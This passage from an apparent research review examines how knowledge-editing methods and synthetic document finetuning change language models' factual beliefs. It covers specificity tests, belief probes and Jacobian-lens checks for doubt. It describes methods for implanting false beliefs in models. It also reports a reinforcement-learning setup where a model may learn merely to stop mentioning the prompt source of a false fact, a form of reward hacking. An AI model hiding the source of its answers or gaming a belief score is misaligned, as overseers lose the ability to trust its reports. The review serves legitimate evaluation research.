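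The multiple-choice study by Gu and colleagues shows how easily unchanged answers can be confused with correct ones. Its appendix describes specificity as keeping the original answer, so an unedited model should score 100%. Because the unedited model scored 16.20% without teacher forcing, the figures must be accuracies. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, accuracy was 12.40%. Although that is a drop of only 3.8 points, at most about 77% of the originally correct answers survived (12.40 divided by 16.20), and fewer did if the edited model also got some new questions right. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model's answers changed on the 84% of questions it got wrong from the start.

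Gu and colleagues also measured drift on unrelated questions directly. For an unrelated question $x_u$, they took the unedited model's own answer $f(x_u)$ and computed how far its log-probability moved in either direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{unrel}}=\big|\log P_{f'}(f(x_u)\mid x_u)-\log P_{f}(f(x_u)\mid x_u)\big|$$

The average was 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. In natural logarithms, these are changes in probability by factors of about 560, 110 and 12. UltraEdit's accuracy barely changed, from 16.2% to 16.7%, so accuracy can stay stable even when the probabilities of individual answers change a lot.

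Accuracy on unrelated facts can even rise after editing. With teacher forcing, RLEdit raised it from 38.2% to 49.2%. The edits probably taught the model to answer in the short form that the data set expects, since edits to other facts are very unlikely to have taught it so many unrelated ones. When another language model graded the answers, the unedited model scored 44.4% instead of 16.2%, which means that many of its correct answers had been in the wrong form. Agreement scoring could count such a change in form as damage.

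### Random facts and neighbours

The simplest test uses facts from a different subject. In Gu and colleagues' example, the edit concerns Superman's fictional universe and the unrelated question is who holds baseball's home run record. Such questions can detect general damage, like the damage from a thousand edits. They are less useful for detecting an edit that wrongly changes related facts, because an error about Superman is unlikely to affect answers about baseball.

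*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, therefore used closer facts in CounterFact. It tests each edit on neighbours, which are other subjects that share the relation and the old object. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, for example, Montesquieu's should still be French. An answer passes if the old object is still more probable than the new one. This test would catch an editor that replaced French with English for everyone. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the question measures a different trait by nearly the same method.

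Researchers still use this test. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) pairs an edit to Tim Cook's employer with a question about who Kevan Parekh works for.

Locate-and-edit methods do well on this test. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-J passed 83% of neighbour questions before editing, 79% after ROME edits and 82% after MEMIT edits. But these editors have an advantage on such questions, because the edit takes effect when the subject's vector enters the changed matrix, and Montesquieu's name produces a different vector from Darrieux's. The same dependence on the name that kept English edits out of Hindi answers also protects the neighbours. An edit can therefore get a high neighbour score even if it is too closely tied to one name.

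### Other facts about the same subject

Questions about another attribute of the edited subject don't have that protection. As with "not", the words after a subject's name can't change the name's vector, so the edit has the same effect at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is painted" as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Only later parts of the model can keep the tower's colour separate from its location.

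Real facts about a subject may depend on one another, so it is sometimes debatable whether a changed answer counts as damage. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* by inventing facts that don't imply one another. They generated random networks with 200 entities and 50 relations, trained small models until they recalled about 99% of the facts, and then edited the models with ROME.

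The models kept more than 99% of the facts that shared the edited relation, but only 17% to 57% of those that shared the edited subject. CounterFact's looser scoring rule would have missed much of this damage because it compares only the original and new objects. In one 12-layer model, the original object was still more probable than the new one for 82% of the same-subject facts, but it remained the top answer for only 25%, so for most of these facts the top answer was neither object.

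Takahashi and colleagues also measured how strongly ROME's weight change acts on each fact. In a six-layer model, the average effect was 19.2 for facts with the same subject as the edited fact and 3.8 for facts with the same relation. This fits the explanation based on vectors. But in the two 24-layer models the gap was much smaller (7.3 to 5.7 in one and 5.9 to 4.7 in the other), and yet fewer same-subject facts survived. The size of the change therefore can't be the only cause, and how later layers process it presumably matters too.

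### Mentioning the edit before the question

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that an edit could affect other answers when the edited subject appeared earlier in the prompt. After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, a small GPT-2 model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt had already mentioned the Louvre. Their benchmark, CounterFact+, tests for this by putting the edited statement before each neighbour question, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The answer should still be French, because Darrieux's mother tongue has no bearing on Montesquieu's. The table gives the percentage of neighbour questions that GPT-J passed.

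| Editor | Question alone | After the edited statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| Constrained finetuning | 79 | 54 |

The unedited model also drops by 20 points, possibly because language models tend to repeat recent words. A fair comparison therefore uses only the last column, where ROME scores 30 points below the unedited model, MEMIT 23 points below and finetuning 9 points below.

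In the unedited row, the model reads the new fact in its prompt, so it is in effect edited in context. In-context editing, which often does best on portability, therefore also puts neighbouring answers at risk.

To detect changes in words other than the old and new objects, the researchers compared the models' full predictions for the next word. With $P$ for the unedited model and $P^*$ for the edited one, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical:

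$$\text{NKL}=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

This can reveal, for instance, that the Louvre edit also makes "Vatican" more likely. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement before the test prompt raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME, elevenfold for MEMIT and 1.6-fold for finetuning. Only these ratios are usable, because the published values, at most 0.000018 on GPT-J, would mean that the edited and unedited models made practically identical predictions, which the other scores rule out. The researchers may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing.

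In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 1,683 edits, each made separately. They added questions about other attributes of the edited subject and counted an answer as correct if the true object was more probable than the new one. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model and editor | Neighbour alone | Neighbour after the edited statement | Other attribute of the same subject |
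|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |

The GPT-J results closely match the earlier ones, and the problem persists in a newer model. The last column shows the largest failures. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may rate "New York" as a more likely colour for the tower than its real colour. One would expect this if the edit had created a bare association between the tower and New York. Wang, Tang and colleagues point out that an editor can score highly on the usual tests if the model simply gives the new object whenever the subject appears, whatever the relation.

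The choice of specificity tests can change whether an edited model scores higher overall than the unedited one. The ROME paper combined efficacy, the paraphrase score and the neighbour score in a harmonic mean, an average that is low if any part is low. On this measure, GPT-J scores about 26 before ROME edits and 92 after. When Wang, Tang and colleagues included the two harder specificity tests, the model scored 34.4 before editing and 33.6 after.

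They traced the errors to attention. After an edit, some heads in the middle and upper layers gave too much weight to the last token of the subject's name. When the researchers restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the new object's probability fell by 54% on one of the two harder tests and by 90% on the other. They then added a penalty for excessive attention to ROME's objective. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on other attributes from 29.4% to 47.7%, still far below the unedited model's 92.7%. The paraphrase score fell only from 99.5% to 96.9%.

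### Other correct answers to the same question

Some questions have several correct answers, and an edit that adds one shouldn't remove the others. RippleEdits includes this as its preservation criterion, and Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, built a benchmark to test it. In one example, an edit adds China to the countries that have hosted the Winter Olympics. France and South Korea should remain likely answers, and wrong answers such as Uruguay and Fiji should remain unlikely. The benchmark also mislabels Japan and Russia as wrong answers, although both have hosted the Winter Games.

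Ma and colleagues' forgetting score combines two effects. Let $r$ be the share of the original correct answers that are now less probable than the most probable wrong one (the researchers give slightly more weight to likelier answers). Let $c$ be the average probability of the correct answers after the edit, divided by the average before. Then

$$\text{forgetting}=1-(1-r)\cdot\min(1,c).$$

If two of ten correct answers fall below a wrong one and the average probability halves, the forgetting score is $1-0.8\times0.5$, or 60%. A similar noise score measures how far wrong answers have risen.

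On LLaMA-2 7B with false edits, ROME scored 94.4% on ordinary locality questions, such as where Big Ben is, but its forgetting score was 93.1% and its noise score 82.5%. The older editor MEND did worse on locality, at 47.5%, but better on forgetting (35.4%) and noise (33.5%), so which editor looks more specific depends on the questions.

The forgetting score probably overstates the loss. All answers to a question share a fixed total probability, so if an edit makes "China" almost certain, the other hosts must become less likely. The model might still name them if someone asked for a full list. The noise has a different cause, because wrong answers closely related to the new object became more likely, whereas the fixed total should have made them less likely too. When Ma and colleagues added terms to ROME's objective that protect the existing answers, forgetting fell to 43.1% and noise to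 20.1%. The paraphrase score fell by only 3.5 points, so the edit can work without much of this damage.

### Changes in facts that look unrelated

In all these tests, researchers decide which facts are close to the edit. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, instead looked for facts that the model represents similarly. They turned 30,319 triplets from a knowledge graph into sentences and compared the vectors GPT-2 XL produced. Two facts can have similar vectors even if no chain of triplets connects them. The researchers call changes in such facts a ripple effect in hidden space.

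They measured the effect by the change in perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a sequence of $t$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If an edit raises the perplexity of an unrelated fact, the model has become worse at predicting that fact.

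The table gives the average change in perplexity for one set of edits concentrated in one part of the knowledge graph. It groups the facts first by their distance from the edit in that graph, then by their distance in a second graph that links facts with similar vectors.

| Edits | Knowledge graph, one step away | Knowledge graph, unconnected | Similarity graph, one step away | Similarity graph, unconnected |
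|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 1 edit | −2.20 | +4.69 | +1.05 | −0.96 |
| MEMIT, 200 edits | −0.66 | +2.61 | +1.18 | −0.80 |

In these two cases, the edit did more damage to facts that people would call unrelated than to its direct neighbours in the knowledge graph. Similarity inside the model predicted the damage better than closeness in the graph did. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that an edit's spread depends on gradient similarity, whether or not the facts are logically related.

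Other rows of the same comparison don't show this pattern. After a single MEMIT edit, for example, unconnected facts in the knowledge graph improved by 4.10 and direct neighbours got slightly worse. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of factual damage, because it can change with a sentence's wording as well as its object, and a few very badly predicted sentences can dominate the average.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also report that even the best existing editor severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. That figure is hard to reconcile with their definition of a significant change, which is a change more than two standard deviations above the mean. They describe the changes as roughly normally distributed, and only about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies that far above its mean. The study gives a reason to doubt specificity tests based only on human judgements of relatedness, but it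 is weak evidence about how much damage those tests miss.

### A perfect score without a new belief

An editor could store the edited prompt and its new answer in a list, return the stored answer when a question matches that prompt exactly, and run the unedited model otherwise. Efficacy would be 100%, and so would specificity under the agreement rule on every test above, because $f_i(x)=f(x)$ for every other prompt. But the model itself wouldn't have changed, and portability would be no higher than before the edit.

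GRACE comes close to this. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) compares it with AlphaEdit and the paper's own method, GLIME, after a long series of edits from the corrected version of MQuAKE. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without teacher forcing. Portability has two parts, a multiple-choice question about the edited fact and a multi-hop question. The multiple-choice question would count as a change of answer format in this report's terms.

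| Editor | Efficacy | Specificity | Multiple choice | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 3.5 | 71.4 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 20.9 | 43.4 | 7.9 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 | 18.4 |

GRACE has by far the best specificity, at 71.4%, and almost no effect on anything else. In this setting it usually failed even on the edited prompt, and its scores on five general benchmarks matched the unedited model's to three decimal places. If Jung and colleagues measured specificity as accuracy, the unedited model might therefore score close to 71.4% too, but they report no unedited baseline for this test.

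Specificity is therefore evidence about belief only when considered together with portability. Portability results must also be checked against specificity, because a model that answered "Italy" to every question about the Eiffel Tower would still name the tower's new country correctly.

### Do methods trade one against the other?

Liu and colleagues argue that precise editing conflicts with what they call semantic completeness. In their view, an editing method focused on the subject's name and the new object neglects the other words in the sentence, such as "not". If so, making an edit more precise should make it less useful for answering other questions.

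The comparison by Jung and colleagues only partly supports such a trade-off. GRACE had high specificity and low portability. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit also had higher specificity than GLIME (51.3% vs. 36.4%) but lower multi-hop accuracy (8.1% vs. 16.8%). On Llama, however, GLIME scored higher than AlphaEdit on both.

GLIME mixes the edits with general examples of better and worse replies, which are meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. When Jung and colleagues removed these examples from Llama's training, both specificity and multi-hop accuracy fell, the first from 37.9% to 18.7% and the second from 18.4% to 11.2%.

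Results from Gao and colleagues on Qwen3-32B support the same conclusion. Their specificity score is accuracy on questions about neighbouring facts. The table lists it beside the portability scores reported earlier, all in percent and without written reasoning.

| Method | Plausible updates, specificity | Plausible updates, portability | False edits, specificity | False edits, portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
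| ROME | 76.3 | 3.0 | 69.9 | 11.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 4.3 | 76.1 | 17.6 |
| Finetuning on direct questions | 88.4 | 86.5 | 52.7 | 23.7 |
| Story, direct questions only | 91.7 | 88.7 | 61.2 | 36.0 |
| Story, multi-hop questions | 90.4 | 93.8 | 83.3 | 89.0 |

On the plausible updates, the methods with high portability also have the best specificity. On the false edits, there is a trade-off between some methods. Finetuning on direct questions scores 6 points higher than AlphaEdit on portability but 23 points lower on specificity. Training on stories and multi-hop questions gives the best results on both measures. The multi-hop questions combine the new fact with facts the model already has, so the training may also help the model retain its existing knowledge.

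The conflict that Liu and colleagues describe may still hold for locate-and-edit methods, but it doesn't seem to limit every way of changing a model's knowledge. However, Gao and colleagues' test doesn't put the edited statement before the question, as harder tests do.

Average scores also don't show whether the same edits pass both kinds of test. If each plausible update had one question of each kind, at least 84% of the updates would pass both after multi-hop training, because at most 9.6% could fail on specificity and 6.2% on portability. With AlphaEdit, at most 4.3% could pass both, despite its specificity of 85.9%. Researchers could measure the share that passes both directly by pairing questions about the same subject. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome would count as a success only if the model gave Italy as the tower's country and still named the same engineer.

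## Does training on documents implant a fact that other answers depend on?

Like Gao and colleagues' training on stories, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) doesn't target selected weights, but it uses thousands of documents for each fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model trained this way believes the fact. They defined belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They measured whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as true.

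### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

One of their false facts is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and possible implications. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for a single fact.

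The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on both. They put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document but didn't train the model to predict the marker. The model could then learn to associate the topic with the marker, which made it less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four grades of plausibility:

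| Grade | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts expert knowledge |
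| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The late events are a weak test because the unedited model already often preferred the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so a version in which the event never happened seemed more likely.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the long description into single-sentence claims, and another model rewrote each claim as a subject with an old and a new object.

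### Smart ovens and bakery budgets

The table describes the six main behavioural tests and their results, using the cake as the example.

| Test | Task for the model | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | Uses the fact, unless it is egregious | Mostly fails | Uses the fact, unless it is egregious |
| Causal implication | Describe heat-safety rules for a commercial bakery | Often uses the fact | Mostly fails | Often uses the fact |
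| Fermi estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Often uses the fact | Mostly fails | Often uses the fact |
| Instruction to doubt | Answer from first principles, after a warning about false training | Large drop | Fails | Slight drop |
| Critique | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450°F | Large drop | Fails | Misses the error, unless the fact is egregious |
| Debate | Defend the temperature for four turns against another model | Often gives up the fact | Fails | Keeps the fact in most grades |

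AlphaEdit's failure is hard to interpret because Slocum and colleagues had to adapt it to material it wasn't designed for. They found that very short claims didn't combine into a coherent story, while longer ones added noise to the subject's vector, on which the edit depends. Adding many more rewordings of each claim didn't help. AlphaEdit also had low portability on the single facts that Gao and colleagues tested, so some failure was likely here too. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the editor and how much from splitting the description into claims.

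Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 40,000 documents, varying how many distinct prompts they used to generate each set. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on varied documents did much better on tests of indirect consequences. Models with similar recall can therefore differ greatly in how much the fact affects their other answers.

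Varied documents may help the model connect the fact with its other knowledge, or they may state more of the consequences, in which case the tests partly measure memory. Searching the training documents for each consequence in the tests would help distinguish these explanations. The smart-oven code is better evidence that the model uses the fact, since writing code differs a lot from continuing a news article or a textbook.

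Models trained with SDF on only English documents also gave the false answer about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. By contrast, ROME's English edits almost never appeared in Russian answers. The two studies used very different models and scoring methods, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that SDF's facts depend much less than ROME's on the wording of the edit.

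### What the judge counts

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better. If it couldn't tell, the researchers dropped the answer. Suppose that of 100 estimates of bakery budgets, 30 assume 450°F, 10 assume 350°F and 60 don't depend on either temperature. The score would be 75%, although the model used the false fact in only 30% of its answers.

Refusals have a similar effect. When asked openly about late events, the SDF models declined to answer 20% of the time and the unedited model 50% of the time, often because the event was too recent. A score of 90% among the remaining answers would mean 72% of all questions for the SDF models but only 45% for the unedited one. Slocum and colleagues report the score among the answers given, which makes the unedited model seem to give the false version more often than it did.

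An answer can also fit the false fact without depending on it. Another implanted claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In one Fermi test, the researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated \$66 million. The prompted model also cited the theory, but estimated \$23 million. Much of the gap arose because the SDF model assumed 68 students per programme and the prompted model assumed 20. Neither answer shows how much the false fact changed the estimate. Researchers could measure that by comparing many estimates from the edited model with many from the unedited one.

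Finetuning on one topic can make a model bring it up too readily. Such a model would score well when a judge checks whether its answers fit the fact it was trained on, even if it didn't use that fact in its calculations.

### Telling the model to doubt itself

The next tests measure whether the model still gives the implanted answer when the prompt challenges it. In one, an instruction warns the model that it has just learned something false and tells it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". SDF models still mostly gave the implanted answer, while prompted models often returned to the original one because their weights still held the old fact.

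In the debates, SDF models often tried to convert their opponent by citing supporting details from the documents. A debate therefore partly tests how many arguments the training supplied. But arguments alone can't explain SDF's advantage, because pasting the whole description into the system prompt, arguments included, worked less well than the best short prompt.

Another possible explanation is that SDF teaches the model to pretend that the false description is true. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend in this way. It did well on direct and multiple-choice questions, but its score dropped sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. SDF models didn't show this drop, so they don't behave like a model that is pretending.

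The result also depends on what a model practises in training. In one variant, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told it to act as if they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. But adding a warning to each document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious facts. The original model could recognize those warnings when asked about them, but training on the documents still changed its answers.

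Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones made no clear difference either. A person would normally give more weight to a reliable source and less to a text labelled as false. So SDF can produce a state that works like a belief in later answers, even though the model didn't acquire it by weighing evidence as a person normally would.

Longer reasoning also had little effect. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it write out up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. The reasoning switched from one answer to the other in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model still answered with the implanted 450°F. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' model sometimes returned to the old fact while reasoning, perhaps because their arbitrary false edits were less plausible.

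SDF, too, worked better when the false fact was more plausible. Plausibility, measured as the probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Egregious facts also needed more documents. For one of them, the share of false answers to open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

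### One model, two laws of gravity

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that the force of gravity falls with the cube of distance, when it actually falls with the square. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when they asked it to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it correctly marked the law as false.

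The model may have kept both laws and retrieved one or the other depending on the task. A physics problem resembles the textbooks in its new training data, while a request for corrections resembles older text in which people point out mistakes. The difference between its answers would then be a method effect, and neither answer alone would show what the model believes about gravity.

Partial confidence could produce the same pattern. If the model only slightly favoured the formula with the cube, it would still use it in calculations, because it needs some formula. When asked to find an error in a text, it might still choose the gravity claim, because it is more confident in the rest of the text and the instruction implies that there is an error.

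To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the model a text with the correct inverse-square law and ask for a critique. If the model accepts that text but rejects the inverse-cube one, it has kept the original law for this kind of task. If it rejects both, the instruction probably encourages it to reject whatever law the text gives. The researcher could also add an unrelated error to the text and see which claim the model rejects. The cake example needs the same checks if a model writes 450°F into its own recipe but objects to it in someone else's.

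### Truth probes on implanted facts

All these tests rely on what the model writes, and a model could learn to write as if it believed something. Slocum and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the model's internal state. They trained their standard probe on vectors from layer 35 of the edited Llama model to separate true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. For the cake, the probe had to classify the statement with 450°F as true and the one with 350°F as false.

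The probe classified most facts as true after SDF, except the egregious ones, and also after prompting. But prompted models often stopped asserting the fact when challenged. A standard probe can therefore classify a statement as true when the model has only taken it from its prompt, so passing this test is weak evidence that the fact is in the weights.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained what they call an adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. After SDF, the probe missed all the false late events and three of the five false earlier events, but it detected most of the other false facts.

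The probe may have detected that the documents presented the false facts as surprising, even if the model believes those facts. The true implanted facts partly control for the style of synthetic text, because a probe that reacted only to that style would misclassify them. But the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web text did. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe down into simpler components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed.

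The probe's failure to detect an implanted falsehood is also limited evidence, because the probe looks for one direction that separates true from false across all topics, and a particular falsehood could differ from the truth in some other way. The test also used a smaller model with 40 facts implanted at once, so the results may not hold for the representations in the 70B model, which learned one fact at a time.

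### When a belief score becomes a training target

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for every fact. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in a tag in the system prompt before its documents. They then put new facts in the tag and checked whether the model treated them as its own knowledge. Their belief rate counts an answer only if it agrees with the fact and never cites the tag or prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning.

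On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the reported rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The same generator wrote the training and test facts. On false claims from two public collections, one of them RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. For the researchers' own facts, the rates at those two training sizes were 0.54 and 0.76. The 0.54 is lower than the 0.65 reported for the same number of training facts, so the higher figures may include answers that cite the prompt.

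The result can change greatly depending on whether answers that cite the prompt count as belief in the false fact. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the false fact in about 90% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the fact without naming its source, which is the behaviour the belief rate measures. An early version gave partial credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers that followed the fact reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78% to 93% of those answers cited the prompt. At a higher learning rate, the model wrote almost no reasoning and scored a perfect 1.0.

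The final version avoided these failures and scored higher than before. But Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. As in Cronbach and Meehl's example of coaching, a higher score means little unless performance that the coaching didn't target also improves. One test of this starts from the true fact, for example by saying that official sources name Ottawa as Canada's capital when the tag names New York. The extra training slightly lowered the belief rate on these questions, and ordinary SDF did better at every level of plausibility. In another test, a user disputes the answer twice. The model kept the false fact in 55% of these conversations, up from 47%, a much smaller gain than the early versions made on the score they were trained to maximize.

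### Looking for signs of doubt inside the model

Because the training had targeted the written answers, Sutradhar and Roger looked for doubt in the model's activations, the vectors it computes while it reads and writes. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector in a middle layer makes more likely in the output. For a vector $h_l$ at layer $l$, the lens computes

$$z_l = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l).$$

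The matrix $J_l$ approximates how a small change in $h_l$ would change the model's final vector. The function $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the result, and $U$ converts it into a score for every token. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". If the count is high while the model reads a claim, the model may be representing the claim as false even if it answers as if the claim were true.

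The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, before the model processes the user's question. The averages cover layers 16 to 28 of 36.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
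| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not in training | 0.013 |

After ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the model shows as few signs of doubt about its implanted fact as the original model does about true facts. The prompt-conditioned model shows almost none about any tagged fact. This second result could mean that the model believes the tagged facts, or that it no longer evaluates what the tag contains.

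The training also reduced these signs outside the tag. With false statements in an ordinary system prompt, the count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the change. The trained models may have become less sceptical of system prompts in general.

The lens results match the models' behaviour only in part. The original model had the highest count of signs of doubt and kept the false fact in just 0.6% of the conversations with two objections. But across 80 facts in the prompt-conditioned model, the count had almost no relation to how often the model kept each fact (rank correlation +0.03, 95% interval −0.20 to +0.26). Campbell and Fiske's warning about a restricted range may apply, since nearly all the counts were low. After reinforcement learning, the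 correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up the facts that produced more signs of doubt.

### What else the training changes

When trained without the marker and web texts, Slocum and colleagues' models often brought up the implanted topic when it wasn't relevant. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding the marker and web texts made this less common, but the models still mentioned their topic somewhat more often than the original model.

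*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The finetuned models, mostly gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, answered direct questions about the implanted facts well but often didn't use the facts in later tasks. Synthetic document finetuning can therefore leave the same gap between recall and use as other editing methods. Slocum and colleagues may have found a smaller gap because they designed each task to make the false fact relevant.

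To make the models use the facts more, Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web texts. They also made the documents more like the tests. For example, if a test asked the model to rewrite TypeScript code, a document might say that EU rules require a certain kind of error handling when programmers rewrite such code. Putting the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents worked best, although some models then became much worse at ordinary conversation. These changes make SDF more useful for the researchers' purposes, but they weaken the tests as evidence of belief, because the training has linked the fact directly to the test situation.

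The training also damaged some models more generally. In 2% to 10% of its outputs, gpt-oss-120b continued past its answer with random tokens or text that looked like a web document. Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. Højmark and Scheurer also report lower scores on general tests of knowledge and of following instructions. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three such benchmarks, but found damage with a test devised by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues in 2026.

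That test asks whether a named thing is real or fictional. From the model's probabilities for the two words, it computes

$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

for each entity $e$, and then subtracts the average for fictional entities from the average for real ones. A difference of 1 means that the model separates them perfectly. Sutradhar and Roger used 24 real entities, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. The figures for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

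| Model | Average $p(e)$, real entities | Average $p(e)$, invented entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became much more willing to accept invented things such as orrenite, which the documents had nothing to do with, but didn't start to doubt real things. For familiar fiction such as Hogwarts, the difference fell less, from 0.992 to 0.925 after ordinary SDF. Slocum and colleagues used more documents per fact and a much larger model, and mixed in web text, so the effect on their models could be larger or smaller.

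SDF doesn't seem to make models accept everything. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes on Llama-3 8B and found that its beliefs about control statements stayed largely stable after SDF. In the lens results, models trained on one false fact still showed signs of doubt about others, though fewer than the original model (0.324 compared with 0.534). Researchers who implant a fact should therefore also ask about false claims that the documents never mentioned. If the model trained on documents about baking cakes at 450°F also accepts that bread dough must rise for a week, its answer about cakes may partly reflect a general tendency to accept unfamiliar claims.

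## Do the failures reveal a bad edit or a bad question?

Suppose an edit to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome changes the model's recall answer from "Paris" to "Rome", but the model still places the tower in France. The edit may have changed the recall answer without changing what the model believes about the tower. Or the recall answer may never have depended on a belief, in which case the question was a poor measure of belief even before the edit.

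### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind both explanations is as follows:

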